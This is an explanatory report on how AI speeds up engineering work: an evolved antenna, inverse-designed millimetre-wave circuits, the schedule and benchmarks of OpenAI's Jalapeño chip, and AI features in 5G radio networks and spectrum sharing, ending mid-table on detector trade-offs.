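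The winning antenna looked like a badly bent paper clip, and an engineer probably wouldn't have drawn it. In NASA's tests, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a conventional pair. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the team changed the scoring and had a new design in about a month. The search improved the design and sped up the task, and it used no neural network or training data.

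### Radio circuits drawn pixel by pixel

Millimetre-wave circuits, which operate at roughly 30 to 300 gigahertz, pose a similar problem on a chip. At 60 gigahertz, a radio wave is 5 millimetres long in air and about half that in a chip's insulating layers. The shape of a piece of metal a fraction of a millimetre across therefore affects the signal, and engineers use such pieces to filter, split and combine signals. They normally start from a familiar shape, such as a coil or a straight line, and adjust its dimensions.

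Inverse design starts from the desired behaviour and searches for a shape that produces it. A team led from Princeton University published a general method for this in *Nature Communications* in 2024. The method divides the available area into small squares, each either filled with metal or left empty. Even a 20 × 20 grid allows 2^400 patterns, or about 10^120, and most of them look nothing like a coil.

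Simulating the electromagnetic field for each pattern would be too slow. If one simulation took five minutes, 100,000 would take almost a year. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict how a pattern passes or reflects signals at each frequency. If the network needs a millisecond per pattern, it can score 100,000 in under two minutes. A search program uses these predictions to improve the pattern, and a full simulation checks the final candidates.

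The team reports that the method produces designs in minutes. That figure excludes the time spent running the training simulations, just as AlphaChip's six hours excludes its preparation. The simulations are easier to justify if engineers reuse the network for many circuits made with the same process.

The researchers combined the new shapes with transistors to make complete amplifiers, then had the chips manufactured and measured them. These measurements are much stronger evidence than simulation alone, since a model may get the rough edges and losses of real metal wrong. They don't show that every design from the method would work, because a team manufactures only a few of its candidates.

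The patterns look almost random, and Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, has said that people cannot really understand them. This makes it hard to correct a chip that misses its target. An engineer knows which part of a conventional filter sets the frequency and can make it slightly longer, but every square in a pixel pattern may affect everything else, so the engineer has to run the search again.

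The network can also be wrong, especially about patterns unlike its training examples. As with any weak test, the search tends to pick designs that the network has scored too highly. Sengupta has warned that the system can produce faulty designs and that human designers still have to correct them. A full simulation catches many of these errors before manufacture.

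## How much of a chip's schedule AI can remove

AI can shorten individual tasks at most stages of chip design, but a project can't finish before its slowest chain of dependent tasks does. Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is the best-documented test of how AI affects a whole schedule. OpenAI used AI to help design it and says the work took nine months, but others have published longer durations.

### Several durations for one chip

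OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and said it believes no advanced high-performance chip has been developed faster. IEEE Spectrum counts the nine months from the first RTL, and gives under 20 months from concept to first silicon. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. In an OpenAI podcast (2025) recorded shortly before tape-out, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had been designing the chip with Broadcom for about 18 months.

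These figures mostly agree once they are put on one calendar:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Work with Broadcom begins, by Altman's count |
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the chip team |
| About February 2025 | First RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers start testing the first chips |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes benchmark results |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of use in data centres |
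| Late 2027 | Most of the planned production |

The February date comes from counting back nine months from tape-out. The May date comes from Shan and colleagues, who say that by late August they had spent three months testing real chips. IEEE Spectrum's figure of 20 months fits if "concept" means autumn 2024. OpenAI had roughly 20 chip engineers then, according to Fortune (2024), which cites Reuters.

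How fast nine months is depends on the starting point. Nine months from finished RTL to tape-out would be fairly ordinary for a large 3-nanometre chip. Nine months from the first RTL is very fast, though it leaves out the roughly seven months in which OpenAI hired people and presumably settled the architecture.

The nine months also end at tape-out, when the design is sent to the factory, although the summary of OpenAI's announcement confusingly describes them as "from design to production". By Shan and colleagues' dates, most of the production will come more than three years after the first hiring.

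### Comparisons with other chips

A high-performance custom chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to design, according to 新智元's *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026), which gives no source for the range. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI cut typical development times in half, which matches Jalapeño's nine months if the usual time is 18. But if the usual range includes architecture work, it should be compared with Jalapeño's 16 months, and the saving is only two to eight months.

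A small, experienced team with a narrow goal could build a first accelerator very quickly even before language models could write RTL. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, verified, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months. OpenAI's Jalapeño will have taken about two and a half years, also counted from the start of the project to use in data centres. The first TPU was a much simpler chip on an older manufacturing process, so the longer schedule doesn't mean OpenAI's team was slow.

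Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft started their AI chip programmes well before OpenAI but have had much less success.

### Who and what made it fast

OpenAI's own explanation is that its software and hardware engineers worked closely together, Broadcom supplied expertise in turning designs into silicon, and OpenAI's models sped up parts of the design. Shan and colleagues also credit money, practical design decisions and a very strong team.

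Many members of the new team had done this kind of work before. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, spent almost nine years on Google's TPUs, and several of those chips worked on the first attempt, according to 新智元. The team grew to about 100 people, not counting Broadcom's engineers, which is small for such a chip.

Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge. Broadcom handled the silicon implementation, which includes the slow work of turning logic into a layout a factory can make. It had already done similar work on Google's TPUs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in the podcast that OpenAI could not have built its own chip "from a total standstill" without Broadcom. A company building those skills itself would need years, whatever AI it used.

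Some of the design choices also saved time. Jalapeño only has to run models, not train them, and it has no older software to support. Its cores and memory are divided into similar slices, so engineers can reuse much of their work on one slice. Other parts of the chip are more complex. Its cores have caches and can run instructions out of order, while most accelerators use memory that the software manages directly. This design avoids some fixed delays, but it relies on fetching data ahead of time, which makes the cores' speed harder to predict. The extra circuitry is probably also harder to verify.

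Spending more can also shorten the schedule, because it pays for more simulation servers and emulators and for faster handling at the factory. OpenAI hasn't published what it spent.

OpenAI says AI helped the team explore possible implementations and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying them. Brockman said human experts usually found that the models' ideas for improving the circuits were already on their own lists, but about 20 items down, and that they would have needed another month to reach them.

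That month is the closest thing to a published estimate of the time AI saved, but it may not have changed the tape-out date. Brockman also described approaching a deadline with Broadcom and letting the models keep optimising until it arrived. If the deadline was fixed, then without AI the chip would have gone to the factory on the same day, but with larger circuits because the engineers' remaining ideas would have been left out. In that case, AI would have improved the design without shortening the schedule.

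Brockman did say in the podcast that AI had helped with the schedule. Blockchain.News' *Greg Brockman Says AI Models Prevented Chip Design Schedule Slip* (2025) paraphrases a post in which he credited the models with preventing a major delay. Preventing a delay saves time, but it means the project kept to its plan, which people had presumably based on their own and Broadcom's experience.

The tools available at the time also limited how much AI could help. OpenAI designed most of Jalapeño during 2025, and in METR's first trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. AI may have helped OpenAI's engineers more, because chip design has better automatic checks than many software projects and OpenAI had unreleased models, but it is still unlikely to account for most of a saving of nine months or more.

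Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but an experienced team with a good partner and plenty of money might also have met it without AI. To separate these causes, OpenAI would need records of how long each job took with and without AI, or a comparable team working without it.

The evidence for a large contribution from AI is stronger after tape-out, when the AI models were newer. The team started with almost no software for the chip and had three large models running well after three months with real silicon. In eight days, it went from running a model across 8 chips to running it across 32. At some settings, throughput more than doubled in under two weeks. Codex wrote much of the low-level code, including programs for a type of attention that OpenAI had never implemented. Writing software for a new accelerator can delay its use for months after the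 chips arrive, so saving time at this stage makes the chip useful sooner.

### Jalapeño's performance per watt

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, a public benchmark for running language models. The test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and replies of about 1,000. At peak throughput, the results in tokens per second for each kilowatt were:

| Model | Jalapeño | Nvidia | Ratio |
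|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 (GB200) | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 (GB300) | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 (GB300) | 1.5 |

Jalapeño also took between 1.7 and 3.6 times less time to complete a request.

The kilowatt figures count only the chips' rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for Nvidia's chips, and leave out the host computers, networking and cooling. By Shan and colleagues' figures, a full Jalapeño system has 128 chips and needs about 160 kilowatts, so the chips' ratings add up to only 56% of the system's power. Shan and colleagues also compared the systems by total power from the grid, and Jalapeño was still clearly ahead.

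All of these numbers came from OpenAI. Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab but did not run the full set of tests. They had no results for long conversations with many turns, which strain a system's memory more and are closer to how agents use it.

They also consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chip a fairer comparison, because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Against Rubin's published results from July, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar. Rubin's results used speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. Jalapeño's results did not, so the chip may have more room to improve.

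Little of this lead comes from AI-designed circuits. Much of the work of generating text is fetching data from memory, and Jalapeño's memory is newer and faster than the memory in the Nvidia chips in the table. The chip also saves energy by keeping data close to the cores that need it. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* attributes the results to such design choices, most of which people made. Ho likewise credited an architecture built around how OpenAI's models move and use data.

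A rough calculation gives an idea of AI's share. Suppose the smaller arithmetic circuits cut the whole chip's power by 4%, which would raise performance per watt by a factor of 1.04. Suppose also that AI-written programs made the whole GPT-OSS model run 1.3 times as fast as human-written ones would have. Together they would account for a factor of about 1.35, leaving

1.9 ÷ 1.35 = 1.4

for the architecture, the memory and the manufacturing process. Both inputs are guesses, and OpenAI doesn't say which of the AI-written programs it used in the benchmark. But on these assumptions, software contributes far more of AI's share than circuit design does. Human programmers might also have matched the AI's programs given more time, in which case that part of the lead would be temporary.

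### Verification and first silicon

A chip's schedule also depends on how long verification takes and whether the first version works. Siemens, which sells EDA tools, regularly has the Wilson Research Group survey chip engineers. In surveys from the 2010s, verification took about 55% of project time on average. Wong and colleagues give a figure of 70%, but that is a maximum share of effort rather than an average share of time.

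In the 2024 survey, only 14% of custom chip projects achieved first-silicon success (a first version good enough for production), down from 24% two years earlier. About three-quarters of projects finished late. The survey covers many kinds of chip and relies on engineers' own reports, so the percentages may not apply to AI accelerators. Still, the low success rate agrees with Wong and colleagues' observation that the first version rarely goes into production.

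Jalapeño probably belongs with the majority. Its first version worked well enough for the benchmarks, but by August a second was already in the factory. Shan and colleagues report that the second version makes it easier for engineers to trace what the chip is doing and should deliver about 25% more performance per watt. They don't describe the first version as faulty, but improving a chip requires another factory run, just as repairing it does.

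### Time in the factory

Fabrication takes two to four months because the factory builds the chip one layer at a time. If a chip needs 80 masks and the steps for each take 1.2 days, the wafer takes 96 days. Better design software can't do much to shorten that. A customer can pay for its wafers to skip the queues between machines, but the processing steps still take time.

A large accelerator then needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its stacks of memory on a shared base and often adds a month or two. For Jalapeño, about six months passed between tape-out and the start of testing. The whole project took about 18 months from the first RTL to the benchmark results, and half of that came after tape-out. Even if AI had produced the design instantly, the results would have come only twice as fast.

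### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The formula for a model's running time also works for any sequence of jobs. Written as a speed-up, with f for the fraction of the total time that becomes s times as fast, it is

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

However large s becomes, the overall speed-up stays below 1 ÷ (1 − f).

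Suppose a chip project takes 24 months, with 12 for RTL and verification, 5 for physical design, 4 for fabrication and 3 for testing the chips. If AI makes RTL and verification ten times as fast, they take 1.2 months instead of 12. The whole project then takes 1.2 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 13.2 months, which is about 1.8 times as fast (24 ÷ 13.2).

| What AI speeds up | Project length | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
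| Nothing | 24 months | 1 |
| RTL and verification, 2 times | 18 months | 1.3 |
| RTL and verification, 10 times | 13.2 months | 1.8 |
| RTL and verification, instant | 12 months | 2 |
| RTL, verification and physical design, 10 times | 8.7 months | 2.8 |
| Everything except fabrication, 10 times | 6 months | 4 |

Once the first part is ten times faster, making it infinitely fast saves only another 1.2 months, and speeding up physical design matters much more.

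The speed-up also depends on which stage of the first part AI improves. Suppose writing the RTL takes 4 of the 12 months and verification takes 8. An agent that writes RTL ten times as fast but only doubles the speed of verification would cut the 12 months to 4.4, and the whole project from 24 months to 16.4. A truthful claim of a tenfold gain in writing RTL would then correspond to a speed-up of about 1.5 for the project.

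Stages overlap in real projects, so these sums are approximate. For example, physical designers often start on early versions of the RTL. If they are already busy, finishing the RTL sooner may save less time than the formula gives.

### Avoiding a second tape-out

The 24-month plan assumes that the first chips work. Suppose instead that testing reveals a serious fault. Engineers need two months to find and fix it and update the layout, the factory needs another four to make new chips, and testing those takes two more. The fault adds eight months:

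| | Fault-free first chip | One serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 24 months | 32 months |
| RTL and verification 10 times as fast | 13.2 months | 21.2 months |

If the fault occurs with or without AI, AI's speed-up falls from 1.8 to 1.5, because AI doesn't shorten the eight months the fault adds. If AI finds the fault before tape-out but speeds up nothing else, the project takes 24 months instead of 32, a speed-up of 1.3. If AI finds the fault and also speeds up the other work, the project takes 13.2 months instead of 32, a speed-up of 2.4.

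No verification tool catches every fault, so a company has to plan around the probability that a chip will need a repeat. If 14% of chips succeed the first time, as in the survey, and the other 86% each need one 8-month repeat, the average delay is 0.86 × 8 = 6.9 months. Raising the success rate to 50% would cut the average to 4 months. That would save 2.9 months, as much as doing all the project's RTL and verification 1.3 times as fast, and the company would also buy fewer sets of masks.

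A team that saves time with AI tools could tape out after 13.2 months of work or spend three more months testing the design. The extra testing shortens the expected schedule only if it raises the chance of success by more than 3 ÷ 8, or about 38 percentage points. A company in a hurry may prefer to tape out early and accept a second round, especially since the fast project with a fault still finishes before the slow one without a fault. A company with less money may prefer to test for longer, because a second round also means paying for new masks.

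Engineers can also use an early first version of a chip while the factory makes the second. OpenAI's engineers wrote software and ran benchmarks on the first Jalapeño chips while they waited, so making a second version probably delayed mass production but not their other work.

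## Getting more data through a radio channel

An operator can improve a base station years after installing it, because software decides how the station uses its radio channel. AI can design the radio circuits, as the Princeton team's AI did, but most trials in live networks change only the software. Any benefit is a design gain, since the same spectrum carries more data.

### Shannon's formula

Shannon's limit for a single radio link is

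C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity, the highest rate in bits per second at which data can get through without errors. B is the bandwidth in hertz, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the received signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (dB), where each extra 10 dB multiplies it by ten. At 20 dB the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, and at 0 dB they are equal.

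A receiver that is 2 dB better has the same effect as a signal 1.58 times as strong. On a 100-megahertz channel, the formula gives:

| SNR | Capacity before | Capacity with 2 dB more | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 666 Mbit/s | 732 Mbit/s | 10% |
| 10 dB | 346 Mbit/s | 407 Mbit/s | 18% |
| 0 dB | 100 Mbit/s | 137 Mbit/s | 37% |
| −10 dB | 14 Mbit/s | 21 Mbit/s | 54% |

The percentage gain is largest where the signal is weak, typically at the edge of a cell or deep inside a building, but users with a strong signal gain more megabits. Averaging each user's percentage gain can therefore give a higher figure than calculating the percentage gain in the total data the cell delivered.

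Real networks fall short of the limit. Larsen (2025), in *From Entropy to Intelligence*, writes their spectral efficiency as

(1 − O) × log₂(1 + SINR)

O is the overhead, the share of the channel that carries something other than users' data, such as control signals and repeated transmissions. SINR is the signal-to-noise ratio with interference from other transmitters counted as noise. AI can reduce the overhead or improve the SINR, which brings a link closer to Shannon's limit but never past it. Cutting the overhead from 25% to 20% lets the link carry 6.7% more data (0.80 ÷ 0.75) at any signal strength.

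### Choosing how fast to send

A base station has to pick a data rate before it knows exactly how good the link will be, a choice engineers call link adaptation. The station packs bits into each radio symbol, from two on a poor link to eight or more on a good one, and adds redundant bits that help the phone correct errors. If the rate is too high, the phone can't decode the data and the station has to send it again, while too low a rate wastes capacity.

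The phone reports its signal quality regularly, but each report is a few milliseconds old by the time the station uses it. Conventional software corrects for this with a simple rule, such as aiming for one failed transmission in ten. It shifts toward lower data rates after a failure and slightly toward higher ones after a success, so it always reacts late.

A neural network trained on past transmissions can instead estimate the chance of success at each rate. Suppose it predicts a 95% chance at 4 bits per symbol, 80% at 5 bits and 50% at 6 bits. On average, these rates would deliver 3.8, 4.0 and 3.0 bits per symbol, so 5 bits is the best choice, even though it fails more often than the conventional rule would allow. The network has to be small because it often has only about 40 microseconds to make its prediction, according to IEEE Techblog's *Orange’s OpenTech 2026 Highlights the AI-RAN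 Silicon Divide and TCO Reality Check*.

### Neural receivers

A radio signal reaches the receiver by several paths, bouncing off buildings and cars, and the copies can strengthen or cancel each other. The receiver has to estimate this distortion and undo it. 5G divides a channel into a grid of short time slots and narrow frequency bands, with one symbol in each square. The transmitter fills some squares with pilots, which are symbols the receiver already knows. If a pilot arrives at half its expected strength, the receiver can double the strength of the data symbols around it. The receiver has to interpolate the distortion for squares between pilots.

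Ericsson's *AI-powered receivers boost spectral efficiency in adverse radio conditions* explains how a neural receiver uses the data symbols, as well as the pilots, to estimate the channel. Their values aren't known in advance, but each data symbol can take only a few, so the pattern of distortion across many of them gives extra information. With a better estimate, the receiver may also need fewer pilots. If pilots fill 2 of every 14 symbols and the receiver needs only 1, the link carries 8% more data.

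In Ericsson's simulations of a base station with 32 antennas, a neural receiver carried 30% more data than a conventional one when the signal was weak. Ericsson equates this to a gain of about 1.5 dB, which is plausible because Shannon's formula gives 34% more data for 1.5 dB at an SNR of −5 dB. When the signal was strong, the neural receiver did about 5% better than an "ideal" receiver with perfect knowledge of the channel. This is possible within Shannon's limit because the ideal receiver still gave up the usual space to pilots.

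The conventional receiver was already close to ideal between −5 and 10 dB, which Ericsson describes as the typical range. The benefit to a network therefore depends on how many of its users have weak signals or are moving fast. Ericsson expects gains of about 10% to 20% for those users.

A more radical approach uses AI in both the transmitter and the receiver and trains them together, so the transmitter learns to send symbols that the receiver can easily decode.

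### Serving several phones at once

A large 5G base station has dozens of small antennas, an arrangement called massive MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output). The station can adjust the signal at each antenna so that the waves add up at one phone and cancel at another. This technique, called beamforming, lets the station send different data to several phones at the same time on the same frequency. Each stream of data is called a spatial layer.

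Shannon's formula limits each layer, but a cell can have many layers. If the station's full power gives one phone an SNR of 100, a single layer carries 6.7 bits per second per hertz. If the station splits its power between four perfectly separated phones, each has an SNR of 25, and together they receive

4 × log₂(1 + 25) = 18.8 bits per second per hertz,

nearly three times as much. Extra layers help far less when signals are weak. Starting from an SNR of 1, four layers carry only 1.3 bits compared with 1.0 for a single layer.

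In practice, the layers leak into each other. If each phone also picks up 5% of the power meant for each of the other three, it receives 3.75 units of interference on top of 1 unit of noise, and the total falls to

4 × log₂(1 + 25 ÷ 4.75) = 10.6.

Reducing the leakage to 2% raises the total to 13.8, a gain of 31% with no change in transmitted power. By reducing leakage, AI could improve a busy cell much more than it can improve a single link already near its limit.

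To keep leakage low, the station needs precise measurements of each phone's channel, and these soon go out of date. At 3.7 gigahertz, a radio wave is about 8 centimetres long. In 5 milliseconds, a pedestrian moves 7 millimetres, but a car at motorway speed moves 15 centimetres, which can make the last measurement useless. A trained model can predict how the channel will change, choose which phones to serve together and narrow down the beams to try. Larsen lists a prototype that cut the overhead of searching for beams by 79%, and a learned scheduler that raised the total data rate by about 20%. Both are research results, so they don't show what a commercial network would gain.

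Larsen puts the average spectral efficiency of busy commercial networks with massive MIMO at 3 to 5 bits per second per hertz, which leaves room for improvement.

### What the 3GPP standards cover

3GPP writes the technical standards for mobile networks and publishes them in numbered releases. According to Converge Digest, Release 18 began with studies of AI for managing beams, predicting the state of the channel, locating phones and optimising the network. Release 19 extends this work to functions closer to daily operation, including scheduling, link adaptation and support for moving phones. The standards provide a framework, but the AI models in current networks belong to the equipment makers.

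Operators can use AI for link adaptation without a new standard, because the base station chooses the rate and the phone decodes the data as usual. A neural receiver can also work in the base station alone if the phone keeps sending the normal pilots. Removing pilots, or training both ends together, requires the makers of phones and base stations to agree on what their devices send. Ericsson says 3GPP has started to study AI in this part of the radio for 6G.

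### Trials in live networks

Most published results from live networks concern link adaptation, and T-Mobile's US trial is the best documented. It began early in the second quarter of 2025 and grew to include Los Angeles, New York, New Jersey and Salt Lake City, according to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson*. Ericsson ran its neural network on its own base-station hardware, where it handled real customer traffic.

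The AI software raised spectral efficiency by close to 10% and download speeds by up to 15% compared with the older rule-based software. According to the companies' announcement, reprinted in TelecomTV's *T-Mobile 5G-Advanced network achieves world first with Ericsson AI-RAN innovation*, these results match those of earlier tests in fewer places, which makes a lucky choice of location a less likely explanation. But the announcement doesn't give the number of cells involved or the method used to separate the software's effect from ordinary changes in traffic.

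Other operators have published less:

- **Bell Canada** tested the same kind of software and reported up to 20% faster downloads and up to 10% higher spectral efficiency. Telecompetitor's *Ericsson Holds Successful Test of AI-Native Link Adaptation* notes that the press release gave no details of the test.
- **Orange Spain** tried Ericsson's link adaptation on its live 5G network in Madrid in July 2026. Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial* reports that it improved performance on equipment that Orange had already installed.
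- **SoftBank**, in Japan, already uses Ericsson's AI software commercially, according to Futurum Group's *Nokia’s AI-RAN Platform Puts a Number on the Software-Defined RAN Bet*. Ericsson claims gains of roughly 10% in spectral efficiency and 20% in download speed for this software, but these are general figures, not measurements of SoftBank's network.
- **Optus**, in Australia, reports live gains from link adaptation and from predicting and compensating for gaps in coverage. Blackman (2026), in *AI-RAN gets real*, also reports a warning from the South Korean operator SK Telecom that such features are hard to extend across networks with equipment from several makers.
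- **AT&T** demonstrated Ericsson's link adaptation on an Intel processor in March 2026. AT&T (2026) presents this mainly as evidence that the software can move between kinds of hardware.
- **Verizon**, like AT&T, reports better data rates, spectral efficiency and coverage from AI features, according to Tomás (2026), in *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test*. It is also introducing an Ericsson system that uses AI to tune its massive MIMO antennas.

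Even the overall gain from Ericsson's software is unclear. In November 2026 the company's chief technology officer, Erik Ekudden, estimated that about 60,000 network nodes were running its AI, with gains of 20% to 25% from the first models. The news site Light Reading reported a gain of about 10% from link adaptation at the same number of base stations. IEEE Techblog, in *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss*, could not find an Ericsson document that reconciles the two. The higher figure may combine several features or refer to download speed.

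### Nokia's forecast

Nokia is aiming for much larger gains with a system, announced in July 2026, that runs its radio software on Nvidia GPUs. Nokia said the system had already improved spectral efficiency by more than 20% and was on track for 50% by 2027 and more than 100% by 2028. Tomás (2026) reports in *Nokia restates AI-RAN target* that in November the gain was still a little above 20%, measured against a "traditional solution".

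The later figures are forecasts. Raising the gain from 20% to 50% would require a system a quarter better than today's, and reaching 100% would require one a third better than that. Each step is larger than the entire gain Nokia has shown so far, and the company plans to take both in about two years.

The evidence for the first 20% is also limited. TelecomTV's *Nokia spruces up its AI-RAN pitch with spectral efficiency claims* reported in July that Nokia's figures came from internal tests under controlled conditions and from its own projections. *Nokia AI-RAN trials yield 20% spectral efficiency gain* (Daws, 2026) reported that by September Nokia also had trial results from operators' networks. In October, T-Mobile completed a live voice call on the system, and the Finnish operator Elisa ran calls, mobile data and other AI work on it at the same time. Those two tests show that the system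 works, but they don't measure any gain in spectral efficiency.

Nokia commissioned a study of its plans, Chetan Sharma Consulting's *AI-RAN* (2026), which is more cautious than the announcement. It calls a gain of 40% to 50% a best-case ceiling for the most demanding sites. Fierce Network's *Nokia’s AI-RAN pitch gets reality check in new study* lists the conditions that have to hold together:

- The cell uses massive MIMO with large antenna arrays, and sends and receives on the same frequency in turn. The station can then learn the channel to a phone from the signals the phone sends.
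- Many users are active at once, in directions different enough for the station to separate them.
- Traffic is heavy in both directions.
- Signals are moderate to good, and interference limits the data rate more than noise does.
- Users move slowly enough for the station's measurements to stay valid.

Spatial layers work best in these conditions. A neural receiver, however, helps most with weak signals and fast-moving users, so an operator can't simply add the largest gain from each method.

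The study also says that about 20% of sites carry 60% to 70% of a network's traffic. If those sites carried 65% of it and all of them achieved the full 50%, while the others gained nothing, the network would need

0.65 ÷ 1.5 + 0.35 = 0.78

times as much radio capacity for the same traffic, assuming all sites started out equally efficient. That is a saving of 22%, which would still be valuable. But many busy sites won't meet every condition. Udayan Mukherjee, Nokia's technology chief for radio and core networks, told Fierce Network that the gain "is not across the network" and that Nokia isn't recommending the system for rural areas.

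The 2028 target also fits poorly with the study's timetable. Chetan Sharma Consulting says the doubling depends on three waves of software reaching full maturity. It expects the first to be ready for commercial use in late 2027 and the second, which includes learned beamforming, in the late 2020s. The third would come with 6G in the 2030s. Nokia might double the efficiency of selected cells by 2028, but a doubling that needs all three waves would come later.

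### GPUs or existing chips

Ericsson runs its AI on the chips it designs for its own radios and base stations. *Ericsson AI in RAN* (de Looper, 2026) describes this as a software upgrade with no hardware change. Ericsson also keeps its AI features independent of any one chip, while Nokia's performance figures currently rely on Nvidia's hardware and software, according to AI News. Nvidia invested $1 billion in Nokia in 2025.

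Nokia argues that GPUs improve quickly and can run algorithms nobody has invented yet. Learned beamforming needs large matrix calculations that are difficult on current base-station chips, so GPUs may matter more for later gains than for the first ones. In London, Virgin Media O2 reported a 20% gain in spectral efficiency with Nokia's existing custom chips, according to IEEE Techblog. If other networks can repeat that result, operators won't need GPUs to match the gains Nokia has shown so far.

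Orange buys equipment from both companies in France and is preparing to test Nokia's system on its live network. De Looper (2026) reports in *Nokia's 2x spectral efficiency bet meets Orange reality* that Orange accepts that AI can improve spectral efficiency but wants to see consistent gains in live use first. At an Orange event in November 2026, its technology chief, Bruno Zerbib, warned against a "risky architecture change" that brings no benefit today. He doubts that already well-tuned networks will see the largest gains, except in special cases. He also objects to paying for software subscriptions on top of expensive GPUs.

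T-Mobile is also waiting for results. It planned field trials of Nokia's system in Seattle, Dallas and possibly Chicago, and its technology chief, John Saw, told Fierce Network that the results would show how well the system worked.

### Baselines, energy and independent tests

A 10% gain over old software may partly reflect how poor the old software was. If engineers could have gained 5% by retuning the conventional rules, AI would have added about 4.8% (1.10 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.048). Ericsson's researchers make a similar point about neural receivers and call for field tests against strong conventional methods. None of the operators' announcements describes such a comparison.

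A convincing trial would switch the AI on and off at random times in many cells and compare the total data carried per hertz, including data for users at the edge of each cell. The published results would include the average and the range, because a figure like "up to 20%" gives only the best result, which may come from one cell in one busy hour.

The energy used by the extra computing could cancel part of the benefit. Suppose a base station draws 1,000 watts and the extra computing adds 150. If the station carries 20% more data, it uses about 4% less energy per bit. At night, when it has spare capacity, it carries no extra data and uses 15% more energy per bit. Nokia says its system will need roughly as much power as existing equipment. Chetan Sharma Consulting notes that nobody has yet measured the combined power of radio processing and other AI work in a busy live network. Nokia hasn't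 published final prices either, so operators can't yet compare the cost of its system with the cost of more spectrum or sites.

Nearly all the results come from equipment makers and the operators testing their products. The operators have some reason to be critical, since they pay for the equipment, but they also like to announce that they were first. Kirby (2026) argues in *Nokia’s AI-RAN strategy needs real-world results, transparent TCO and deep vendor partnerships* that most operators will want live data and clear total costs before they buy. Vodafone opened a laboratory in Málaga in November 2026 to compare GPUs, Intel processors and custom chips. Its results should be more useful than the makers' own, though a laboratory can't reproduce everything that happens in a live network.

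### How long a gain lasts

Growing traffic gradually uses up any improvement. Worldwide mobile traffic rose by 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Ericsson figures in IEEE Techblog. If a cell is already full and its traffic grows at that rate, an efficiency gain of g postpones the next shortage by

ln(1 + g) ÷ ln(1.22) years.

| Gain in spectral efficiency | Time before the cell is full again |
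|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months |
| 20% | 11 months |
| 50% | 2 years |
| 100% | 3.5 years |

With the gain from AI link adaptation, an operator could therefore wait about half a year longer before buying spectrum or building a new site. Even this short delay can save a lot of money across thousands of busy cells, especially if the AI upgrade needs no new hardware.

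## Sharing spectrum between users

An operator that has run out of capacity could also borrow frequencies that somebody else holds but isn't using. Sharing adds capacity by using idle spectrum, while AI inside one operator's network gets more data through each hertz. Giannoulis, Donato and colleagues point out in *Dynamic and Collaborative Spectrum Sharing* that the licence-free bands used by Wi-Fi and Bluetooth are overcrowded, while many licensed bands may be largely unused.

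### Why licensed bands sit idle

A regulator usually gives a licence holder sole use of a band across a large area for many years. Phones and base stations pick channels within their band in milliseconds, but people still decide who gets each band, on a time scale of years, according to RCR Wireless' *DARPA announces new Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*. Each holder needs enough spectrum for its busiest hour, and much of it goes unused the rest of the time. A naval radar may need its band only where there is a ship.

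Suppose five networks each need 10 megahertz for 20% of the time and 2 megahertz otherwise. With fixed bands, they need 50 megahertz in total. If their busy periods are independent, then 94% of the time at most two are busy at once, and 26 megahertz (2 × 10 + 3 × 2) is enough for all five. Real networks would save less, because many of them are busy in the same evening hours.

### Listening before transmitting

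A radio that borrows a channel has to repeat four steps:

1. Measure the energy in each channel.
2. Predict which channels will stay free for long enough to be useful. A radar that sweeps past at regular intervals is easy to predict, while an emergency call is not.
3. Choose a channel, a time and a transmission power.
4. Transmit briefly, then listen again and leave if the licence holder has returned.

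The detector in step 1 can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm reports a signal when the channel is free, which wastes an opportunity. A missed detection reports a free channel when the licence holder is transmitting, which causes interference. If the licence holder transmits 30% of the time, and the detector has 5% false alarms and 1% missed detections, then

time others can use = 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%

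time with interference = 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.3%

The second figure is a share of total time. The licence holder loses 1% of its own transmissions, which might be acceptable for a video stream but not for a safety radar.

Engineers can make the detector more cautious by lowering the energy level at which it reports a signal, but it then mistakes noise for a signal more often. If the readings follow bell curves, the same detector offers these choices:

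| Missed detections | False alarms | Time others can use | Time with interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 66.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 57% | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 40% | 42% | 0.003% |

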